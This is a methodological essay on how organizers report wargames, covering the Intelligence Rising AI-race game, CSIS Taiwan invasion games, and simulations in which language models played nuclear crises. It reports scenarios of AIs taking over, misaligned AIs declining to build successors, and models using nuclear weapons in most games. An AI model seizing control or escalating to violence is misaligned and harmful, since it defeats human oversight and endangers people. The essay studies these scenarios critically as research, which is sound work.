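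Companies have good reasons to withhold some results. For example, publishing the details of an exercise about how attackers might break into a power grid would help attackers. But outsiders should give a withheld exercise no weight in an argument until someone independent has seen the record.

### When one run is enough

There is a good case for reporting a dramatic moment even if it was rare. When the claim is only that something could happen, readers don't need to know how often it did. A planner who had never imagined cheap speedboats and missiles overwhelming a carrier group's defences learns something from one engagement, and would learn little more from hearing that it happened in three exercises out of ten. Innovation games exist to produce such moments, so leaving out the best one because it was rare would defeat their purpose.

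The frequency of an attack across games can also understate the danger from a deliberate opponent. If one red team in 43 finds an attack that works, a planner shouldn't treat it as a 2 per cent risk, because a real enemy who finds the attack can choose to use it every time. This reasoning doesn't apply to outcomes that nobody intends, such as a war that both sides stumble into. For those, readers need to know how often the outcome occurs across runs, which they can't learn from a single story.

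A good example from the AI games is the run in which misaligned AIs refused to build successors because they doubted that they could control a superintelligence any better than humans could. This contradicts the common assumption that a dangerous AI would want progress to go as fast as possible. Readers of the story argued about it without needing to know anything more about the game. One pointed out that competition might push an AI to build a successor regardless, and another thought that a system only slightly cleverer than people might be able to solve the control problem. The idea now has to be judged on its own merits.

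A dramatic move in a game shows that a player thought of it and the facilitator let it work, which is slightly less than showing that it is possible. Facilitators have to rule quickly on inventive moves, and one participant in the AI Futures exercise complained that this limits accuracy. A move that succeeded because nobody in the room knew enough to object may be impossible in reality.

Claims of novelty also need checking. One reader of Sentient Futures' account wrote that the prospect of governments branding animal advocates as terrorists was important and "something I hadn't thought of before". The account was clearly worth publishing for that reader, but the US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, and campaigners have gone to prison under American laws of this kind. A possibility that surprises 19 players and their readers may be familiar to any lawyer in the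 field, so organizers should ask one before reporting that their game has uncovered something new.

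## Organizers as interpreters of their own games

Organizers who publish every run in full still have to interpret the record, and it often supports more than one interpretation. In the runaway AI game, the interior minister held up the shutdown order for 37 minutes. An organizer who has long thought governments too slow to deal with AI will probably conclude that she dithered, while one who worries about panicky officials will conclude that she kept her colleagues from blindly cutting off two hospitals. Both have read the log accurately, and both become a little more confident in what they believed before the game.

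Confirmation at the reporting stage means that organizers read an ambiguous record as support for a view they already held. They can do this without being dishonest, but not when the record is clear, since nobody could read 37 minutes as five. RAND's analysts run the same risk when they pick out the judgements most critical to players' decisions. Organizers can also blame a surprising result on weak play, as Daniel Kokotajlo perhaps did in thinking that China could have been more aggressive. Outsiders can't know whether the organizers would have looked for weak play after a result they expected.

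Bias in a game's design is a separate problem from confirmation bias, although the two often favor the same conclusions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they built Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early. When governments then fall behind in most runs, even a hostile outsider would find this in the notes. A second reader of the same notes can check for confirmation bias, but checking for design bias takes another game on the same subject, made by people with different expectations.

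### Three facilitators and 43 games

Intelligence Rising is the best public example of organizers interpreting their own AI game, because its organizers explain their method. Their study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, came out as a preprint in October 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025, with the same claims. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. Some games had more than one facilitator, but at least 32 had only one. All three men helped design the game and write the study.

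Facilitators have a lot of power in this game. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies, and it can keep either choice secret. The facilitator decides the results using dice and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, then narrates the next two years. The three facilitators sometimes ruled differently, for example on how to handle the nationalisation of a company and how to judge the safety of a very advanced AI system.

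After each game, the organizers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form with the story of the early, middle, late and final stages and a ranking of eleven themes by how strongly they had featured, among them espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. When the study began, its fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a refresher document made from their own forms. The facilitators settled on three questions: what decision-makers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recur, and how their own views had changed. Each wrote a separate list of answers. In a session led by Saeri, the three facilitators then put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and named the groups.

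Writing separate lists was a good precaution because it kept the facilitators from simply going along with the most confident colleague. It would have worked better if they hadn't already been swapping lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections aren't independent. Saeri gave an outside perspective on the procedure, but the facilitators themselves sorted the notes on their own views and named the groups. The forms had also fixed eleven themes in advance, so the facilitators already had a list of things to look for when recalling a game.

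Before the first of the 43 games, the designers had already drawn lessons from 30 earlier sessions, which they reported in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). A reader could start to identify what the later games added by setting aside the lessons that appear in both papers.

### The lessons they drew

The facilitators agreed on five insights for policymakers:

- AI poses many risks to society, from disinformation to human extinction.
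- It can destabilise society well before it becomes radically transformative.
- A few companies and states hold most of the power to steer it.
- Governments will keep dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they slow progress or prepare for the next.
- Cooperation is very hard.

The list begins with "After overseeing 43 games", but the passages on the first three insights draw almost entirely on published research and real events, such as the concentration of talent at DeepMind and the scramble for Nvidia's chips. These insights may be true, but the games did little to establish them, and a reader who sees the number 43 could easily think they did. Only the insights about slow governments and difficult cooperation rest mainly on what players did.

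The answers to the question about recurring behaviour are closer to the record. They fall into twelve themes, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game rule beside most of the trends, which few organizers do. These five show why that is useful:

| Theme | What the facilitators saw | What the rules contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | When research is public, companies almost always race one another | Teams have scores for research capacity and progress |
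| Races are destabilising | In "quite a few games", the side that is behind attacks the leader | Victory conditions, and scores for soft, hard and cyber power |
| Governments react late | Government teams deal with harms from AI products that already exist | New technologies bring ready-made "concerns", and unresolved ones lower a stability score |
| Cooperation is hard | In the few games with a deal to slow down or develop AI jointly, usually at least one party cheats | The facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it wants to cheat |
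| US elections disrupt strategy | A change of party, particularly from Democrat to Republican, often breaks earlier commitments | A dice roll decides an election every second turn |

The other seven themes are espionage and cyberattacks, several teams reaching the most advanced AI on the final turn, blocs along national lines, frequent but rarely decisive crises over Taiwan, tension over autonomous weapons, hoarding of talent and other resources, and supply disruptions that slow AI without stopping it.

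The rules of a game partly explain each theme in the table, and rereading the notes can't remove their influence. Confirmation bias is clearer in some of the organizers' looser remarks. Players often objected to a future in which one company grows rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this under misconceptions about AI. They allow that the players may have been realistic about markets, but they also suggest that people struggle to imagine extreme scenarios, and they call the episode a potential blind spot in strategic foresight. If the players had readily accepted the scenario, that would presumably have looked like support for it too, and a game can't test a view that either response would seem to support.

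The facilitators similarly interpret how players' concerns changed during a game. Early on, players talked about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later about catastrophe. The facilitators take this as a sign that the game broadens players' perspectives. It may, but the technologies in the game also grow more dangerous from turn to turn, and players may just have been discussing the technologies they faced at the time. CSER presents the workshop as a way for decision-makers to experience the tensions and risks of competition over AI, which gives its organizers a reason to prefer the first explanation.

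### What memory had to supply

For 26 of the 43 games, nobody filled in a form. Facilitators had written reports to clients for about a quarter of all the games, some of which may fill gaps. Otherwise the facilitator had to remember who proposed what, in which order, what the other teams knew and how the game ended. Some of these games were nearly four years old, and each facilitator had run at least 15 that followed the same basic plot. In the games with only one facilitator, neither of the other two had been there, so they couldn't correct his memory.

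During play, the facilitators ruled on free-form actions as they came in, and in online games they also had to follow several video chats and a stream of private messages. They admit that this made it harder to keep a full picture of the game world. The forms were also written from memory, though while it was still fresh.

Facilitators are unlikely to forget rare, dramatic events such as a nuclear strike, or which game they happened in. Remembering how often something happened is much harder. To say that governments were usually reactive, a facilitator has to weigh dozens of small decisions in each game, including early proposals that came to nothing and left no trace. Someone who has spent years explaining to players that governments act too late will probably recall late actions more easily than early ones. The lessons use phrases like "in most games" and "a large minority of games", although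 the rankings on the 17 forms could have supplied some counts. If the themes that facilitators remember as common also scored high on the forms, readers would have a reason to trust the facilitators' memories of the other 26 games.

### "No team delayed"

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever held back radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The claim is striking, partly because many of the players knew and cared about AI safety.

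This theme deserves more trust than most of the twelve. A single counterexample would refute it, and a facilitator who hopes people will be careful with AI would surely remember a team that was. He also put the question to the team himself, which gave him a specific moment to remember.

The finding depends on what counts as a delay. In the same study, players sometimes pause AI development before anyone reaches the top level of the technology tree, where radically transformative AI sits. In a few games, states agree to slow down or to build it together. In ordinary language, some of those players delayed the technology over safety, but the study doesn't count them because they stopped before they had a system to deploy, or because several teams made the decision jointly. An analyst who expected companies to behave responsibly might have counted them, changing "never" to "in several games".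 Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't explain what they counted as a delay, so readers can't tell whether they decided this before or after looking at the cases.

The number of real refusals is also uncertain. Some games ended before anyone reached the top level, and in a few the facilitator may not have offered the choice. Even 43 clear refusals would be consistent with teams delaying about 7 per cent of the time, because at that rate 43 games would pass without a delay about one time in 20. If only the 17 games with forms count, the figure is about 16 per cent. Even for those 17 games, the forms show whether teams refused only if the facilitator thought a refusal worth writing down, which is doubtful when every team refuses.

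Even if the claim about play is right, readers should be careful with the claim about the world. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. A team gains nothing by waiting at that point, because there is no next turn in which the extra safety work could help. Real companies, however, expect to exist the following year. This problem comes from the game's design and would remain even if the facilitators' memories were perfect.

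### "Pausing prevented catastrophe"

The claim about pausing is weaker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that pausing before AGI frequently led to better outcomes and that this caution, "though perhaps less realistic", often prevented catastrophe in their games.

Saying that a pause "prevented" a bad outcome is a claim about what would have happened without it, and no run can show that. Groups that agree to pause are probably also more trusting and more worried about safety, so they might have done well anyway. The outcome also usually depends on a dice roll for safety, and the facilitator has some say in how safe the system is. A facilitator who believes that extra time makes AI safer will tend to give a group that paused better odds. A good ending then follows from his belief, and he may later remember it as evidence for that belief.

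Sorting the cases by outcome causes a further problem. The remark about pausing answers a question about what makes games go well. People answering that question recall games that went well and look for the cause, so they may not think of a pause in a game that ended badly. Suppose, for illustration, that players tried to pause in eight games. In three the pause held and everyone survived, and in five somebody cheated and the game ended in conflict. The three successes would support the statement that pausing prevents catastrophe, while the five failures would be listed under "cooperation is hard" as examples of cheating. Both statements would be accurate, but anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause needs to know that it worked in three games out of eight.

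A small table would provide most of what is needed. It would list, for each game, whether anybody proposed a pause, whether the pause held, and how the game ended. The facilitators could probably fill it in for the 17 games with forms, since each form describes the ending.

### From the games to advice for governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues state in their *Futures* abstract that their lessons come from a "simulated environment". None of their recommendations, which they kept short for readers without much time, mentions the game. "Outcomes leading to positive futures almost always require coordination," they write, adding that this applies to both companies and nations. This summarises what three people remember of 43 games, but it is worded as a claim about the world, and nobody has observed enough futures with advanced AI to know what positive ones almost always require.

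Their advice on nationalising AI companies has a more complicated origin. They recommend that governments explore the option early, and they warn that it will be harder in the United States. In the games, Chinese teams nationalised companies more easily, and the facilitators concluded that this helped China to develop AI safely. But when a US team tried it, the facilitators demanded extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. Nationalisation was harder for US teams because the facilitators thought it would be harder in reality. They are very likely right, but they believe it because of what they know about American politics, and the games added no evidence for it.

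### How much a supportive report should move a reader

Some invented numbers help to show what confirmation costs the reader. Take a claim about play, that governments in most runs acted only after a danger had done harm, and a reader who thinks it is as likely to be true as false. The organizers already favour the claim. If it is true, their report will support it 90 per cent of the time. If it is false, the record is vague enough that their report will still support it 70 per cent of the time. After reading a supportive report, the reader should believe the claim with probability

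(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

The reader's confidence in the claim has risen from 50 per cent to 56. Suppose instead that an analyst with no stake in the matter reads the same record, and that she reports support 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent when it is false. Her supportive report should raise the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to 80.

The organizers recognise a true claim more often than the analyst does, 90 per cent of the time against 80, but their supportive report is weaker evidence because they also find support more often for false claims. The analyst is four times as likely to report support for a true claim as for a false one, while the organizers are only about 1.3 times as likely. It would take six supportive reports from such organizers to move the reader as far as one from the analyst, and those six would have to be independent,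 which reports by the same people are not.

Organizers' reports are most informative when they go against the organizers' own view. The organizers would write such a report only 10 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 30 per cent if it were false, so it should lower the reader's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to 25. A negative report from the analyst would lower it to 20, only slightly further.

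### What the organizers can say in reply

Organizers can reasonably answer that they know the game best. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator may be the only person who knows about every secret action, and he knows why he ruled as he did. An outsider with 17 forms would miss a lot and might misread the rest. This is a strong argument for letting organizers describe what happened, but a weaker one for letting them alone decide what it means, because knowing the game better raises the first rate in the thought experiment without lowering the second.

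The Intelligence Rising team can also point out that they disclosed their position unusually fully. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". They add that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, that they recruit new facilitators through their own networks, and that players have mostly been young, educated and well-off people in Europe and North America. They sometimes offer a rival explanation for what they saw. For example, they report that somebody championed AI safety in almost every game, but mention that this could reflect players' personal biases or a cynical bid for soft power.

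Disclosure gives readers a reason to discount a report but doesn't show them by how much. If the organizers in the thought experiment found false support 30 per cent of the time instead of 70, their report would move the reader's confidence to 75 per cent instead of 56. A list of the authors' affiliations doesn't show which rate applies. Disclosures also appear in the sections on methods and limitations, which busy readers looking for the recommendations are least likely to read.

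The most persuasive reply is that the facilitators changed their minds. They say they are strongly committed to Western values, yet over the years they became more willing to accept China winning a race to advanced AI, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the independence of Western states. They had watched players in the role of China take safety at least as seriously as players in the role of the United States. By the logic of the thought experiment, an unwelcome conclusion like this deserves extra weight as a sign that the facilitators were paying attention. But it is poor evidence about China, because many of the people playing Chinese leaders were Americans and Europeans, who found those roles less comfortable than Western ones. The facilitators also doubt that a confident portrayal is accurate.

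Most of their other changes of mind strengthened views they already held. They now worry more about a race, see agreements between rival states as more important, and believe more strongly that AI developers respond to incentives rather than information. They were also surprised by how much a game could change players' beliefs, which reflects well on the game.

### Pressure from sponsors

Many organizers also have a sponsor who hopes for a particular answer. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) identifies the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor as the people most able to spoil a game. Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, borrows a list of conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects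 to repeat an experiment exactly. He thinks all of these may apply to the superiors, senior players and sponsors of any wargame on an important question of national security.

Most of Downes-Martin's examples concern changes to a game during play. He once watched a senior officer and the sponsor's representative overrule the director and alter a major game halfway through. The sponsor lost information it needed, and nobody could compare play before and after the change. He advises a director in this position to explain the damage, obey if directly ordered to, and record in the game report who demanded the change and how it affected the results.

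The same rule would work for the report itself. If a sponsor asks the organizers to drop a finding or soften a sentence, they can note the request and their answer there. Sponsors would probably make fewer such requests if they knew readers would see them. A public body might accept this condition, but a company paying for a private workshop might well choose other organizers.

Organizers can also find out early which results will cause trouble. Downes-Martin tells directors to ask the sponsor in person what they want, why they want it and why they don't already have it, and to find out who has a stake in the results. He also tells them to ask when the sponsor is changing jobs, since the report has to be ready before then. He thinks the safest arrangement is for directors to have no career interest in the outcome and for their organisation to have money that the sponsor doesn't control.

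In 2017 he chaired a group of experienced wargamers who looked at how games mislead decision-makers. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) attributes the worst cases to careerism, corruption and hostility between services. At best, the deception comes from well-meaning people who are sure they are right and avoid anything that might contradict them, which is confirmation bias in people with somewhat more power to act on it. The group wants sponsors to play the enemy, never their own side or the umpire.

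Its definition of a valid game is less satisfactory. It requires honest and complete reporting, but also that the sponsor accept the game as valid, so a sponsor who dislikes an honest report could make the game invalid by rejecting it. The group presumably included this condition because a report that the sponsor discards changes nothing. The definition would be better without it, since the sponsors most likely to withhold acceptance are those who already favour a particular answer.

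Nothing in the Intelligence Rising study suggests that a client ever asked for changes, but more than half of the games were paid workshops, and the clients included AI companies and insurers. The organizers encouraged facilitators to prepare for the study by rereading the reports they had written for clients. A report for an AI company will naturally focus on what interests that company, and that emphasis may have affected what the facilitators remembered. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, helped fund the research, as did a private donor. A funder can influence research without pressuring anyone if it chooses researchers it agrees with.

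### Remedies

An outside analyst is the obvious remedy. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend an independent review board with real authority, which would examine a game from its objectives through to its analysis. For Intelligence Rising, somebody who hadn't seen the twelve themes could read the 17 forms, group the events and compare the results. This would take little work, but the analyst would have only what the facilitators chose to write down, and for the other 26 games there is often nothing to read. The organizers could also ask players whether anybody had proposed a delay. They could probably still find many of them, because in 38 of the 43 games the players belonged to an existing group, such as a university course or a think tank.

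Organizers can also write down, before the next run, what would count against their view. The organizers of Intelligence Rising might write: "We expect no team to delay deploying the most advanced AI. It would count against this view if a team with a working system waited at least one turn and gave safety as a reason, or if a company kept to an agreement to wait." This would settle what counts as a delay before anyone knew which definition was convenient. The organizers should send the statement to someone outside the team, because they could later change a private note. This only helps with views the organizers already hold, so a new idea from one run has to be tested in a later one.

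The easiest remedy is to print the organizers' disagreements. The Intelligence Rising facilitators wrote three separate lists and then merged them, and readers see only the merged list. They learn that some facilitators are more pessimistic than others, but not which ones or why. An appendix with the original lists would show which lessons all three had reached separately and which one person had proposed and the others had accepted in discussion. Members of Downes-Martin's group also sorted their ideas into clusters, but they did so silently and argued about them afterwards. The group then did something close to printing the original lists. In the weeks after the meeting, members wrote their own short papers on what makes a wargame valid and useful, and the group printed them in full alongside its joint conclusions.

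## Publishing outcomes across many runs

Facilitators can count how their games ended even when they disagree about what the games mean. An aggregate outcome is a statement about how a set of runs turned out, such as "The AI took over in 12 of 20 games." Counting corrects some faults of memory and storytelling, because organizers who list every run can't leave out the dull ones. But the count still depends on which runs they include, what they fixed before play and how they classify each ending.

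### Twenty invented games

Suppose a group plays a game about advanced AI 20 times. One player acts as the AI, and the organizers roll dice before each game to set the AI's goals. The dice give it hostile goals in 13 games. It takes over in 11 of those and in one of the other seven, in which it means well but decides that people can't run things safely. The group correctly reports that AI took over in 60 per cent of its games.

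If h is the share of games in which the dice make the AI hostile, the headline figure is

takeover rate = h × 11/13 + (1 − h) × 1/7

| Share of games with a hostile AI | Takeovers across all games |
|---|---|
| 65% (13 of 20, as played) | 60% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 20% | 28% |

The players behave the same way in every row, so the headline result depends partly on the odds set for the dice. It also depends partly on luck, because dice that give the AI a 50 per cent chance of being hostile produce 13 or more hostile AIs in about 13 per cent of 20-game sets.

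The group would do better to publish "11 of 13" and "1 of 7", which readers can combine with their own view of how likely hostile AI is. Both rates are rough, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 55 to 98 per cent for the first and under 1 to about 58 per cent for the second.

Readers also need to know how the organizers arrived at 20 games. Suppose they abandoned three more at the end of the evening with no winner. Leaving these out can bias the rate, because games the AI wins quickly finish on time, while games in which people hold out run late. If people would have survived in all three, the rate falls to 12 of 23, or 52 per cent. Test games are different, because their results may reflect a fault in the rules that the organizers later fixed. Organizers can fairly keep tests out of the main count if they label them as tests before play and report how many there were. Otherwise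 they can decide afterwards that a disappointing game was only a test.

The organizers then need a coding rule, which is a written definition of each ending. For example, in four of the 12 takeovers, the ministers might still be in office and sign whatever their AI advisers recommend. If "takeover" requires people to lose their positions, the AI took over in eight games, or 40 per cent of all the games. Either definition is defensible if the organizers choose it before play. Somebody other than the facilitator should apply it, since the facilitator's rulings helped produce the endings.

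Real records pose the same problem. *War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Reid Pauly, a Brown University political scientist who used the archives of Cold War games to study when senior American policymakers would use nuclear weapons. They seldom did, even when the control team asked them outright. In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency order but never got the chance to give it. One attendee thought the control team should have gone back and asked the team, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. Whether this game counts as nuclear use depends on the coding rule, and when there are only a few cases, one game noticeably changes the result.

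### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, is one of the fullest public accounts of a series of runs. It reports 24 runs of a game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Rules based on past campaigns and weapons data settle most of the fighting, so umpires have little to decide. Each turn covers three and a half days of war, which lets players get through several weeks of fighting in one day of play.

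The team first ran a base scenario three times, with every assumption set to its most likely value. Then they changed assumptions, such as whether Japan lets American aircraft fight from its bases. They had identified 25 uncertain assumptions, which make about 33.5 million combinations even with only two possible values each, so they had to choose which to play.

They also published their rule for coding outcomes. China wins if its troops outnumber Taiwan's on the island, because with enough ports and airports it will eventually prevail. China loses if most of its landing fleet is gone and it hasn't captured enough ports or airports to keep landing troops. Any other outcome is a stalemate, which may be trending in China's favor, trending against it or undecided. Project staff classified each game when it ended. Most games stopped after about three weeks of a war that would generally take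 months, so the staff were often judging where an unfinished campaign was heading. Sometimes they played a few more turns themselves to find out.

Cancian and colleagues report these results:

| Group of runs | Clear Chinese defeat | Stalemate going against China | Stalemate, undecided | Stalemate going China's way | Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base scenario | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
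| Pessimistic (assumptions mostly favour China) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Optimistic (assumptions favour Taiwan and its allies) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwan fights alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Ragnarok" (no US bases in Japan) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Their summary begins by stating that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion "in most scenarios". By the strictest reading of the table, that happened in seven of 24 games. Adding the stalemates that were going against China brings the total to 15. The researchers' main test, however, was whether Taiwan remained autonomous, and it was still autonomous when play stopped in 22 games. The success rate is therefore 29, 63 or 92 per cent, depending on the rule. "Most" is true under two of the three rules, but the summary doesn't make clear which one it uses.

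The mixture of runs affects the total just as the dice do in the invented example. About three-quarters of the games were pessimistic, because the base scenario had gone well for Taiwan and the researchers wanted to see how much bad luck it would take to change the result. This was a sensible test, but it means the overall total understates how well Taiwan does under the assumptions they consider most likely. Grouping the results lets readers see this.

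Even "pessimistic" covers a variety of games. The appendix lists the assumptions behind each run and shows 16 different combinations, 12 of which the team played only once. Some pessimistic runs also include an assumption that helps the defenders, such as extra aircraft shelters in Japan. The United States lost 90 aircraft in one pessimistic game and 774 in another, mainly because some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them on the ground. Cancian and colleagues warn against treating such descriptive figures as statistical projections.

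Some of their counts don't agree. The text mentions 19 pessimistic games, then 18, and two optimistic ones, while the appendix lists 18 and one. Only the appendix's counts add up to 24. The text refers to 13 pessimistic stalemates but itemises 12. Those 12 and the three defeats leave three of the 18 games without a stated ending. Average Chinese aircraft losses in the optimistic games are 18 in a table but 290 in the closing summary. The same table gives 290 as the combined American and Japanese loss, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. None of these errors overturns the main conclusions, and readers can spot them only because the team published so much. But the appendix doesn't record how each game ended, and a column for that would have settled most of the discrepancies.

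The rules changed as well. Early in the report, the researchers state that the same rules applied to the first run and the last, but they later explain that players' expertise led to slight changes throughout the project. For example, several players pointed out that the United States keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea at all times, so the team added them. The change made the game more realistic, but it also means that two runs with the same listed assumptions may have used different rules.

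### From 24 games to one headline

Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022) summarised the result five months before CSIS published its report, when readers couldn't yet look up which assumptions led to which outcomes. After publication, Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* reduced the series to two conclusions, that China was unlikely to succeed and that all sides would suffer heavily, and a single set of losses, in which China loses 90 per cent of its landing fleet, 52 major surface warships and 160 warplanes. Those figures match the averages from the base scenario, which the team played three times.

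Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) briefly reported the range of results, from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. Reporting a range is more informative than naming a winner, but without the conditions behind each result, it can suggest that anything might happen. China won only when Taiwan fought alone and in the Ragnarok scenario, which the designers created to find out what China would need to win despite American intervention.

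Conditions matter even more when readers compare one series with another. The Washington Times (2023) noted that the US military keeps the results of its games secret, but that analysts and organizers have said China often wins them. Cancian and colleagues suggest several reasons, other than disagreement about the war, why these results differ from CSIS's. Many official games use short turns and cover only the first few days, when Taiwan's side is weakest and reinforcements haven't arrived. Some deliberately put a plan under extreme stress. A game that ends on the fourth day and one that ends on the twenty-first could follow the same war and produce opposite results.

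CSIS then studied a blockade of Taiwan. *Lights Out?* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) reports on 26 games with a wide variety of scenarios and finds that a blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) adds that China's options ranged from coast guards boarding merchant ships to attacks on American and Japanese forces, while Taiwan could stay passive or try to break through. Teams on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so.

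Five of the 26 games were "free-play", which implies that the designers settled some of these choices beforehand in the other 21. When designers assign a high level of violence, a game can show the losses such a war would cause, but not whether the teams would start one. "Escalation occurred in X of 26 games" would therefore combine assigned escalation with escalation the teams chose. A figure for the five free-play games alone would be more informative, even though it would cover far fewer games.

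A CSIS report on nuclear escalation over Taiwan, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reprinted, handles this better by giving the count at each stage. In 12 games, the Chinese team faced a crisis because its invasion was failing. In seven of those it recommended using nuclear weapons. The American team's response then varied:

| American response | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the conflict | 2 | China keeps part of Taiwan |
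| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China keeps part of Taiwan |
| Attacked cities and other civilian targets | 3 | Global catastrophe |
| Used nuclear weapons against Chinese military operations | 1 | Return to the situation before the war |

A global catastrophe followed in three of the seven games (43 per cent) in which a Chinese team had recommended nuclear use, and in three of the 12 (25 per cent) in which China's invasion was failing. Neither percentage is the chance that an invasion of Taiwan ends in catastrophe, because many invasions in the game might never reach that crisis.

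### Recording every run automatically

Human games produce few runs, so some researchers have designed games to produce more. SIGNAL is an online game in which three players lead countries that can trade, sign treaties, and use conventional, cyber and nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme, built it with colleagues in California. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Experiences with SIGNAL*, explain that the software logs every action, trade and message, with the game number, the round and whose turn it is. Analysts can then use the log to code whether a game "went nuclear" and how early. The record doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and a second analyst can apply another definition to the same log. Because the rules are fixed, there is also no facilitator whose rulings could affect the outcome.

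The total number of games needs explanation because the games had different kinds of players. If a player's connection fails, the others can carry on with a computer-controlled replacement. When too few people were online, SIGNAL team members sometimes joined so that a game could start. Most sessions in the research studies had paid players, but about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public. A computer opponent may use nuclear weapons more or less readily than a person, and a designer knows which behaviour the study is looking for. Analysts can allow for these differences if the log records who or what occupied each seat.

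The International Crisis Wargame, which Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran with colleagues, takes a similar approach with small groups acting as a cabinet. About 580 people played. The organizers varied whether a group could disrupt its rival's nuclear command systems with a cyberattack and whether its own were vulnerable to one. Each group chose its response to the crisis, and its members answered survey questions. The published results compare groups' choices under each condition rather than naming a winner. Groups that feared for their own systems didn't rush to strike first, while confidence in a cyberattack encouraged more aggressive plans against the rival's nuclear forces.

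No group that runs games about advanced AI appears to have published a tally of outcomes by run. The AI Futures Project and the organizers of Intelligence Rising describe outcomes only in phrases such as "in a few cases" and "in most games". The RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues report has no endings to count, though RAND could count its players' recommendations.

The AI Futures Project has the most to gain from a tally. Its organizers would have to list the AI's goals and any changes to the scenario beside each ending. With five kinds of goals and three versions of the scenario, even 30 runs would average only two per combination. That is too few for percentages, but readers could see whether the third world wars happened under one set of conditions or several.

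### Games played by language models

Language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, which nearly eliminates the shortage of runs. The result that has attracted the most attention comes from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, who set models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of his 21 games, or 95 per cent.

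Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) presents a share of games, 20 of 21, as a share of the time. Each game has two sides, which makes 42 seats. If only one side used nuclear weapons in each of the 20 games, a model opted for them in 20 of 42 seats, or 48 per cent. If both sides always did, the figure is 40 of 42, or 95 per cent. Measured by turns, the rate would be lower, since a model that fires once in a long game has declined to fire on every other turn. The headline suggests that models use nuclear weapons at nearly every opportunity, which a count of games can't establish.

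League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but did not see it at first. They put models in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and let the models set their own aims. The crisis ended without war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons heavily.

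League and Dawson infer that escalation may come from the objectives a game gives its players. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training data full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson add that a few runs of each version can't separate the two explanations. If all three runs with an objective went nuclear and none of three runs without one did, the result would still be only moderately strong evidence that the objective mattered, because randomly dividing three nuclear and three non-nuclear games between the two versions would produce that split one time in 20.

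Their game also differs from Payne's in at least two ways, since his players had set goals and chose from a menu of moves. Putting the studies side by side shows which combination is missing:

| | Players set their own aims | Players have a set objective |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson: demonstrations at most | League and Dawson: heavy nuclear use |
| Menu of moves | Neither study | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games |

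The top row suggests that an objective can be enough to lead to nuclear use without a menu. Filling the empty cell would show whether a menu that includes nuclear options is enough without an objective. Playing a hundred games in each cell, with the same models and crisis, would give each rate to within about ten percentage points.

That experiment still wouldn't separate the effects of objectives and training data, because an objective may bring out a tendency that the model acquired in training. Researchers would have to keep the game fixed and change the players, for example by giving people the same roles and instructions. If officials who had to settle the dispute on Red's terms also used nuclear weapons, the game would be the main cause. Pauly's findings suggest that officials might be slower to use them, although the scenarios in his archives were different.

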